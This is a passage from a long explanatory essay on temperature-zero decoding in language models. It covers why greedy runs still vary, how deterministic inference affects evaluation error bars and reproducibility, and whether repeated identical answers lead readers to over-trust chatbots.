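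Some commercial models fix the temperature at 1, so users can't make a greedy run even if the service returns token probabilities. G-NLL is then no longer justified, because the probability of a random sample is a worse guide to uncertainty than the probability of the greedy text. Lowest Span Confidence may suit this case better, since it worked on sampled answers in the 27-setting test.

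## What does a test at temperature zero leave out?

Many developers test models at temperature zero so that the score won't change from one run to the next, though repeated runs on an ordinary server can still differ. Even when the runs match exactly, the score is based on one answer per question and leaves out how the model divided its probability among possible answers.

### Why runs at temperature zero differ

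*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that the programs ChatGPT wrote still varied at temperature zero. It listed several disputed explanations, including rounding, unreliable graphics processors and the design of the model. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to rounding combined with the way servers group requests.

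Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding a second 4 gives 1230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

A network's scores come from a huge number of such sums. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the processor divides the work. In a large batch, one core can do a whole sum for one request. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

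Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got results identical to the last digit, which is evidence against the popular alternative explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish in a random order. Changing the batch size did change the results. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests.

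These differences are tiny and rarely change which token is most probable, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model assigns "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A slight change in rounding can reverse the order. Greedy decoding then outputs "butter", and the rest of the recipe continues from a different word.

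Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's responses to one prompt vary at temperature zero. It asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with 1,000 tokens per response. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

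The 992-to-8 split reflects how often the server's load shifted the scores toward each token, not how strongly the model preferred one. Rounding could reverse their order only if the two tokens had almost equal probabilities, so sampling at *T* = 1 would have picked them about equally often. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true, and the near-tie was between wordings rather than beliefs about where Feynman was born.

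A model can also be uncertain even when its output at temperature zero doesn't vary. In the 45/30/25 example, A leads B by 15 percentage points, which is normally far too much for rounding to overturn, so 1,000 greedy runs would all produce A.

### How much the answers change

Near-ties can affect test scores as well as wording. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best of the ten runs scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher than the worst.

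The table shows the results for two of the models when each prompt included a few solved examples. The "mixed" columns show the share of questions that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others. This share equals the gap between the highest and lowest scores possible when picking one of the ten answers to each question.

| Task | GPT-4o: same answer in all ten runs | GPT-4o: mixed | Llama-3-70B: same answer in all ten runs | Llama-3-70B: mixed |
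| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following directions | 99.6% | 0.4% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| European history | 81.2% | 17.0% | 73.3% | 20.6% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 31.2% | 69.5% | 22.7% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% | 63.0% |

The overall score varied much less from run to run than the individual answers did, because answers that changed from wrong to right offset others that changed from right to wrong. A tester who saw two similar scores could easily conclude that the model had given the same answers both times.

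The exact text varied even more. GPT-4o gave the same answer in every run for 99.6% of the directions questions, but the same text for only 46%. On college mathematics, its ten texts for a question were never all identical. Longer outputs matched less often, which fits the near-tie explanation, since a longer text has more points where two tokens may be almost equally probable.

All five models are now old, and Atil and colleagues warn that their answer-extraction program relied on many hand-written rules. They also couldn't inspect the servers. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic. This supports the idea that the variation comes from how services run the models, although it doesn't separate the effect of batching from that of the other optimizations they switched off.

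### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the routines that add numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. One of these routines is attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. A server might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 when it has four cores free, and into fewer parts when it is busy. The new routine fixes the part size at 256, so it splits this sum into three parts of 256 and one of 232 however many cores are free. With these changes, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical.

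The fixed-order routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved fixed-order routines, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing this slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, another program for running models.

Adding numbers in a fixed order makes the rounding errors the same on every run, but it doesn't make the most likely token any more likely. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, the model prints "eggs" every time, even though the gap is only 0.001. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different processor or software version may still give different numbers. After such a change, every run might print "butter", although the two probabilities would still be almost equal.

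### Steadier scores, wider error bars

If the greedy runs match exactly, the test score stays the same however often a developer repeats the test, but that doesn't make it precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions it could have contained. A tester wants to know how well the model would do on questions of that kind, not just on the ones in the test.

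Let *x* be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and let σ² be the variance of its score over repeated attempts at that question. If each answer scores 1 or 0, σ² is *x*(1 − *x*). The law of total variance says that the variance of the average score on *n* questions is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the choice of questions, because some are harder than others. The second comes from the random draw of an answer. A tester can divide the second term by *K* by drawing *K* answers to each question and averaging their scores, but can reduce the effect of the first only by using more questions.

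Miller then considers a true/false test in which each answer is one token and the model's chance of success at *T* = 1, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is the variance of *x*, which is 1/12. The average variance within questions is the average of *x*(1 − *x*), which is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if *x* was above one half and always gets it wrong if *x* was below, so every *x* becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and the variance within questions falls from 1/6 to zero.

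The table extends his example to a test of 100 questions. The last column is the standard error, the typical distance between the test score and the model's true average.

| Method | Between questions | Within questions | Total | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *T* = 1, one answer each | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| *T* = 1, four answers each | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 3.5 points |
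| *T* = 1, probability of the right answer | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 2.9 points |
| *T* = 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 5.0 points |

Greedy decoding is no more precise here than a single random answer. The total variance is 1/4 in both cases, but resampling can remove two-thirds of it at *T* = 1 and none at *T* = 0. Greedy decoding would need 300 questions instead of 100 to match the 2.9 points in the third row.

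Miller prefers the method in that row when the answer is a single token. It scores each question by the probability of the correct token, so if A is correct in the 45/30/25 example, the score is 0.45. Greedy decoding would give a score of 1. Both methods are deterministic, but only the first reflects the model's uncertainty in the score.

For a more extreme case, suppose one model has a 55% chance of answering each question on a true/false test correctly at *T* = 1, and another has a 95% chance. Both score 100% at temperature zero. A third model with a 45% chance scores zero, although at *T* = 1 its expected score is only 10 points below the first model's, while the first model's is 40 points below the second's.

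In Miller's first example, the average score is 50% at both temperatures. In his second, the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the average at *T* = 1 is 2/3. Three-quarters of that range lies above one half, so greedy decoding scores 3/4. It also raises the variance between questions about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

In this second case, greedy decoding has a slightly lower total variance than a single random answer, 0.19 compared with 0.22. But drawing two answers to each question at *T* = 1 reduces the total to 0.13, and the result still estimates the average for *T* = 1.

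Whether the move from 2/3 to 3/4 is a mistake depends on what the tester wants to measure. Miller makes an exception for someone who wants to study the model at the new temperature. The 3/4 figure is right for a product that will use greedy decoding, but not for one that samples at *T* = 1, as any product must if it is built on a model whose temperature is fixed at 1.

The size of both effects depends on how much the model's answers to the same question vary. Miller chose an even spread because it makes the calculation easy. If a model's chance of success is close to 0 or 1 on nearly every question, the variance within questions is already small, and setting the temperature to zero changes little. GPT-4.1 comes closer to this case on the graduate-level science questions, where the most common answer had an average share of 89%. The average score may also move less in practice than in the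 second example, since Song and colleagues saw little change in multiple-choice scores between temperatures of 0 and 1.

### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue more broadly that testing with one deterministic output "underestimates both capability and fragility", making a model look less able and more reliable than it is. They support this with experiments on classification, instruction-following and reasoning.

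To measure fragility, they reworded the questions in four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, without changing the correct answers. They divided each model's accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. With greedy decoding, this ratio was between 0.75 and 0.84 for GPT-4o, depending on the task. With a majority vote of ten samples at *T* = 0.7, it was between 0.87 and 0.93. Most of the other 16 models showed the same pattern.

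These results count against the claim that greedy decoding hides fragility, because accuracy dropped more in the greedy runs than in the votes. Testing only the original wording would have hidden the drop, and a tester can reword questions at any temperature.

In the instruction-following experiment, open models summarised news articles under conditions such as a length limit, a list of names to include or a neutral tone. A summary succeeded if it passed a threshold on each of five scores, one for content and four for the conditions. The greedy method produced one summary. The other method sampled eight at *T* = 0.7, kept those with the best combined score on the four conditions and broke ties by content score.

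| Model | Greedy summary succeeds | Best of eight succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 49% | 68% |
| Llama-3 | 48% | 64% |
| Gemma-2 | 45% | 58% |
| Llama-2 | 34% | 40% |
| Phi-2 | 30% | 35% |

The comparison favours the second method because it gets eight attempts instead of one and chooses among them with the same scores that define success. If a model met all the conditions in 10% of its samples, at least one of eight independent samples would meet them 57% of the time. The experiment also included a single random summary, whose score would show how much of the gain comes from randomness and how much from choosing among samples, but that score is missing from the results table.

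The figures also need checking. Joshi and colleagues write that the gains for the strongest models level off at 10 to 13 points by about eight samples, but their table shows gains of 16 points for Llama-3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B at eight samples.

In a related test, the models labelled reviews and online comments by sentiment and sarcasm after seeing a few examples. A vote of 16 samples beat greedy decoding by 8 to 22 points for most models, a surprisingly large gain for a task with two or three possible labels. If the label is a single token, greedy decoding already outputs the most probable label, and a vote of many samples should return the same one. Joshi and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding can choose a wrong label because its exact wording is slightly more probable, even when the right label is more common among the samples. This can happen when an answer has several wordings,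 such as "computer" and "PC", but a fixed set of labels leaves little room for it. The chart meant to show how accuracy rises with the number of samples still has the word "Placeholder" in its caption.

The gains from voting followed a plausible pattern. They were largest when the samples were moderately divided. They were small when the samples nearly all agreed, because the vote then repeats the greedy answer, and when the samples were spread almost evenly over the labels, because no label then has a clear lead.

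They tested reasoning on two sets of arithmetic problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. They compared one greedy solution with 8 to 32 sampled ones, split each solution into steps, and merged solutions whose steps were similar in meaning. With 16 samples, a typical arithmetic problem produced about four to six distinct lines of reasoning. For example, a model might add up a school's ticket sales by day in one sample and by ticket type in another. The greedy solution was often no more probable than some of the sampled ones, much as "a X" was less probable than "b Z" in the earlier example.

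Their main measure is the share of greedy decoding's failures that are "collapsed failures", problems that greedy decoding gets wrong but at least one sample gets right. They call this share substantial on all three sets and conclude that deterministic decoding leads evaluators to misdiagnose reasoning ability.

This measure sets a low bar for ability. Answering a yes-or-no question with eight coin tosses would give at least one right answer 99.6% of the time, so nearly every greedy failure on StrategyQA would count as collapsed if the samples were that random. On GSM8K, Song and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B imply that at least 94% of its greedy failures would count as collapsed with 128 samples. The measure also doesn't count the reverse case, in which greedy decoding is right and most samples are wrong, as with Qwen2-7B and the karate classes.

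A majority vote is a fairer test because it doesn't require knowing the answer, and it improved on greedy decoding by wide margins in Wang and colleagues' experiments with older models. So there is good evidence that one greedy answer can understate what a model achieves with several attempts and a sound way to choose among them. But the word "kills" is no more accurate for ability than for uncertainty.

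Joshi and colleagues also argue that a safety test with one deterministic output per prompt can miss harmful outputs that are rare but possible under sampling.

Most of these objections concern greedy decoding or the use of a single output and don't apply to fixed-order arithmetic, which makes the network's scores repeatable but leaves the choice of decoder open. LMSYS's version works with sampling at temperatures above zero, so a tester could fix eight seeds, draw the same eight summaries on every run, and choose the best one. Joshi and colleagues, however, treat greedy decoding as the kind of deterministic inference that Thinking Machines Lab promotes.

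### Repeating an output or a distribution

Joshi and colleagues grant that identical runs are useful for debugging and audits, even if the printed answer represents the model poorly. They also accept that such runs have a use in reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. One program usually generates the responses and another computes the adjustments. If the two round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the second program adjusts a model that differs slightly from the one that wrote the text. In a Thinking Machines Lab test on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when the lab did not correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs' numbers matched exactly.

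Training also went smoothly with a standard statistical correction for the mismatch, so exact agreement is not the only remedy. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* likewise reports lower rewards over 100 steps when the training and inference programs used different routines. LMSYS trained the same model twice from the start and got identical reward curves. This kind of training relies on sampling to produce varied responses, so it uses randomness and exact repetition together.

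For testing, Joshi and colleagues distinguish exact repetition of an output from distributional reproducibility, their term for repeated runs producing different answers in about the same proportions. A system can have either one without the other.

Suppose an update changes a model's probabilities for answers A, B and C from 45%, 30% and 25% to 40%, 39% and 21%. Greedy decoding prints A both times, so a test that compares outputs detects no change, although B is now almost as likely as A. The test would also detect no change if the probabilities became 95%, 3% and 2%. But if "eggs" and "butter" are nearly tied as the next word, a new processor could reverse their order by changing each probability by a thousandth. The printed word would then change and the test would fail, although the distribution is practically the same.

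A model's average success rate can be reproducible even when some of its individual results aren't. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature, write test cases for 43 software requirements and repeated the task three times. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

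Checking a whole distribution takes more work than comparing two strings. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in A's share from 45% to 40% on one question, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,500 samples from each version of the model. A change from 45% to 95% requires only about a dozen from each. If the answer is a single token and the service returns its probability, one run of each version is enough.

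A tester can also combine the two kinds of reproducibility. With fixed-order arithmetic and seeds 1 to 50, a model will give the same 50 answers at *T* = 1 every time. Anyone with the same hardware and software can then repeat the test exactly and see roughly how the model divides its probability among possible answers. Another 50 seeds would still change the estimate a little.

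## Do people take a repeatable answer for a confident one?

A tester can compare whole distributions, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads one answer. The worry about temperature zero is that a reader who asks again and gets the same answer will take the repetition as a sign that the model is sure, and rely on the answer too much. Experiments support several of these steps separately, but there appears to be no published study that changes only the temperature and measures how confident readers are.

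### What a second run can tell a reader

Suppose a calibrated model splits its probability 95/3/2 on half of a reader's questions and 45/30/25 on the other half, and the reader can't tell which kind of question they have asked. The greedy answer is then right 70% of the time on average. If the reader runs the question again and gets the same answer, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that it is right:

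$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

A second greedy run matches the first whether the answer is right or wrong, so the last fraction is 1 and a match doesn't change the odds that the answer is right. A fresh sample at *T* = 1 matches a right answer 79% of the time and a wrong one 49% of the time, because wrong answers come mostly from the divided questions. A match at *T* = 1 is therefore evidence that the answer is right.

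| Further runs, all matching the first answer | Chance it is right, greedy runs | Chance it is right, samples at *T* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 79% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 70% | 95% |

If the first extra sample differs from the greedy answer instead, the chance that the greedy answer is right falls to 49%. Someone who only repeats the greedy run rarely gets that warning, because the answer changes only in the occasional near-tie. Treating the repeated answer as confirmation is like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it said was true, an example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

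So the reader's reasoning is sound if the system samples but mistaken if it decodes greedily, and the reader can't tell from the screen which it is doing. Asking again within the same conversation is a poor check even at *T* = 1, because the prompt now includes the first answer.

The right-hand column also assumes a calibrated model, but real models repeat some mistakes when they sample. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three more responses to each trivia question in a set. All three supported the original answer on four of the nine questions a DeepSeek model got wrong and two of the eight Claude Sonnet got wrong. Even ten independent matches may therefore deserve less trust than the table implies.

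### What readers make of agreement

The study closest to having people ask the same question again is *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, by Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025). They showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, either one GPT-4 answer to a question or ten, and told them to imagine that they had asked ten separate times. Five participants considered whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The ten answers to that question gave different explanations but agreed on the main point.

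One of the five said the consistency "made me feel that the model is very confident in its answers", and supposed it was drawing on a reliable source. Another said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Both were right about Jupiter, and because the answers were sampled at *T* = 1, their agreement carried some information. Ten greedy answers would have agreed at least as well, but that agreement would have carried no information.

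The questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust between seeing one answer and seeing ten. With 19 people divided among four questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also isn't obvious whether seeing ten answers would raise or lower trust, because the answers can agree or conflict. One participant who got conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, but another thought that varied answers to a factual question showed how much the model knew.

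In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, then went through the same questions again using follow-up prompts such as requests for sources. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Some said they had become more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer. Others mentioned sources or extra information, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from repetition.

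An older experiment gives a clearer case of mistaking repetition for evidence. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which the researchers treated as correct, and others named Germany. One participant explained, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages." But the researchers had made the extra passages by having ChatGPT paraphrase the first ones, so the second passage naming Germany added no more evidence than a second greedy run would.

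### When the answers conflict

Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the assistant's. The table combines the study's groups. In the last row, the assistant's answer is the one that appeared in two of the three passages.

| What the participant read | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
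| Two or three passages that agreed | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

One passage persuaded 14 of 15 people, which left almost no room for repetition to persuade more. Disagreement had a larger effect, but it didn't help people tell right from wrong. Seeing a conflict lowered the share who switched to a wrong answer from 95% to 69%, and the share who switched to a right one from 95% to 71%. The groups are small, so only the general pattern is worth relying on.

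The conflicting passages lowered people's ratings of the assistant's ability. They may also have encouraged closer reading, as some participants said the differences made them stop and think. But average scores on three comprehension questions were about the same with and without conflict. Lee and colleagues report a benefit after adjusting statistically for factors such as how many of the passages were correct. This benefit was clear for people who read two passages but absent for those who read three.

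Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, using help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's replies included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

| Theta's reply | Theta right | Theta wrong |
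| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

People often agreed with Theta more when it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

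Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with these wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment couldn't test whether contradictions also make people less likely to agree with correct answers. Some of the difference could also come from the three questions themselves, since the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random.

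Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, fixed both problems by writing contradictions into both right and wrong replies. The 604 participants agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the contradictory ones. These figures combine right and wrong answers, but they still suggest that contradictions made people trust the right answers somewhat less. Agreement with wrong answers averaged about 80%. If contradictions had lowered agreement only with wrong answers, participants would have had to accept nearly every consistent wrong reply to produce the 23-point gap, a rate well above the 83% in the earlier experiment.

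Some participants first watched a short video that presented language models as machines. Their agreement with contradictory replies was even lower, at 57%, compared with 87% for consistent ones. What people believe about the system evidently affects how they respond when they see an inconsistency.

In both experiments the contradiction was inside a single reply, so a reader could find it without asking again. Greedy decoding removes only contradictions between runs, so it doesn't prevent this kind.

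The best evidence that variation between answers can help people doubt the right claims comes from people who can't check an answer by looking. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people to identify unreliable claims in image descriptions. Participants heard one description, a list of nine (three each from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini), or a summary of where the nine agreed and differed.

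| | One description | List of nine | Summary of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged correctly as false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims flagged wrongly | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Rated reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

With the summary, people found about five times as many doubtful claims, and a smaller share of their suspicions were mistaken. But the researchers deliberately picked ambiguous images, and comparing three models reveals errors that repeated sampling from one model would not reveal. Participants who heard several descriptions based nearly all of their suspicions on inconsistency, so they would probably have missed a mistake common to all nine descriptions.

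Results with several AI advisers are less encouraging. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people saw predictions from three AI systems on tasks such as judging whether an offender would commit another crime. They switched to the majority prediction more often when all three systems agreed. When the systems disagreed, people more often kept a correct first judgement, but they also made less use of good advice, and their accuracy didn't necessarily improve. Readers can infer from a disagreement that something is doubtful, but they still have to decide which answer to believe.

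### Asking again in court

A lawyer who asks which side should win a case may get a firm answer from a model that is close to undecided. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same 500 questions with the temperature at zero. The questions were based on real cases, and each gave the facts and both parties' arguments. All three models sometimes changed which party they chose when asked the same question again.

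In this case, the user benefits when decoding isn't fully deterministic. A lawyer who asks the model twice which party wins and gets different answers learns not to rely on either. If the server did its arithmetic in a fixed order, the model would name the same party every time, and the lawyer would lose that warning even though the legal question would be no clearer.

For a 2024 concurrence in *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit asked three chatbots, ten times each, for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained." The court had to decide whether a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him under the federal sentencing guidelines. Newsom found a common core in the replies and thought their differences in wording resembled the way ordinary speakers differ.

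Repeated sampling suits a question about a phrase's ordinary meaning better than it suits most questions, because that meaning depends on how people use the phrase. A spread of replies could then reflect a real spread in usage, which ten greedy replies from each model would have hidden. But the thirty replies can't be treated as a sample of thirty speakers, because the ten from each chatbot estimate that chatbot's distribution, and three chatbots trained on much of the same text may share a bias about how people talk.

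### Coding texts for research

Social scientists increasingly use language models instead of teams of human coders to label texts. A researcher might ask a model whether each of 1,000 business pitches shows a scientific approach to decisions, and then test whether founders who take that approach raise more money. Temperature zero appeals to these researchers because anyone who repeats the labelling should get the same data.

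Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn against treating such labels as fixed facts. They borrow the distinction between reliability and validity from the study of human coding. A measurement is reliable if repeated trials give the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher means to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. A model that labels every pitch full of promotional language as "scientific" could be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

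Greedy decoding makes one kind of reliability automatic. Researchers often measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Two identical greedy runs agree on every text, so kappa is 1, the highest possible score. With two human coders, that score would mean that two people had read the texts and reached the same judgements. With two greedy runs, it means only that the software worked as intended, and a pitch that the model would label "scientific" in 55% of samples looks as settled as one at 99%.

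The protocol that Camuffo and colleagues propose therefore varies the prompt wording, the random sample and the model. For example, three prompts, five samples and two models would give 30 labels per text. At temperature zero, the five samples would be identical, leaving six distinct runs. Those six would still be informative, because in the team's demonstrations, minor choices such as prompt wording or model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A researcher who tried only one prompt, at temperature zero, would see none of that variation. An unscrupulous researcher could try prompts until one gave the desired result, then report that the result replicated perfectly.

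Stable errors can also create false findings. Suppose half of the 1,000 founders raised money, and half of the pitches in each group are truly scientific. If the model wrongly labels 50 of the funded founders' pitches as scientific and makes no other mistakes, it is 95% accurate. Yet its labels will show scientific pitches from 60% of funded founders and 50% of the others, when the true rate is 50% in both groups. Repeating the greedy run would reproduce this false difference exactly. Averaging many samples would not remove it either if the model usually gives the same wrong labels. Camuffo and colleagues therefore point to methods that correct the estimates using texts with trusted labels.

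They also advise against using a model's labels where experts disagree about the concept, because researchers should report that disagreement too. A single label hides it, and getting the same label on every run makes the concept look more settled than it is.

### Temperature or presentation?

A reply at *T* = 1 also shows the reader a single answer, often in the same assured tone. In the 45/30/25 example, someone who asks once might see A, B or C, with no sign that the probability was split among the three. Lowering the temperature makes this reader more likely to see A, but it doesn't make the answer look more confident.

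Several findings suggest that tone and presentation cause much of this misplaced trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that users consistently overestimated the accuracy of three models, especially when they read the models' default explanations. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The study multiplied rates like this one by how often each model worded a wrong answer confidently, and estimated that users would rely on a confidently worded mistake nearly 10% of the time with GPT-4o and 40% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could change the wording without changing the temperature, although models are not yet good at hedging in proportion to how much their sampled answers vary.

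Temperature starts to matter when the reader asks again. If two people put the 45/30/25 question to a sampling model in separate conversations, they get different answers 64.5% of the time. With a 95/3/2 split, they get different answers about 10% of the time. With greedy decoding, their answers practically never differ, so it hides the most disagreement on the questions where readers most need to see it.

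In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, compared with 26% after a wrong answer with both. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so readers misled by an explanation may be the least likely to run the question again and discover that the answer varies.

People who do discover it may not change their behaviour much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people worked with an assistant that was often mistaken. They noticed, rating how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time on the last trial. Those who had been less sure of their own answer were easier to persuade, and people who turn to a chatbot are usually unsure of theirs.

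An experiment could separate the two explanations. Two groups would ask the same model the same questions and get the same greedy answers, which keeps accuracy equal. Participants would rate their confidence in each answer, ask again in a new conversation, and rate it once more. The second reply would be generated at temperature zero for the first group and at *T* = 1 for the second. If temperature zero creates false confidence, the first group should become more confident after the second reply, even on questions where the model's probability is split between answers and the greedy answer is wrong. A third group would read the first answer in hedged wording and not ask again, to test whether tone has the larger effect.
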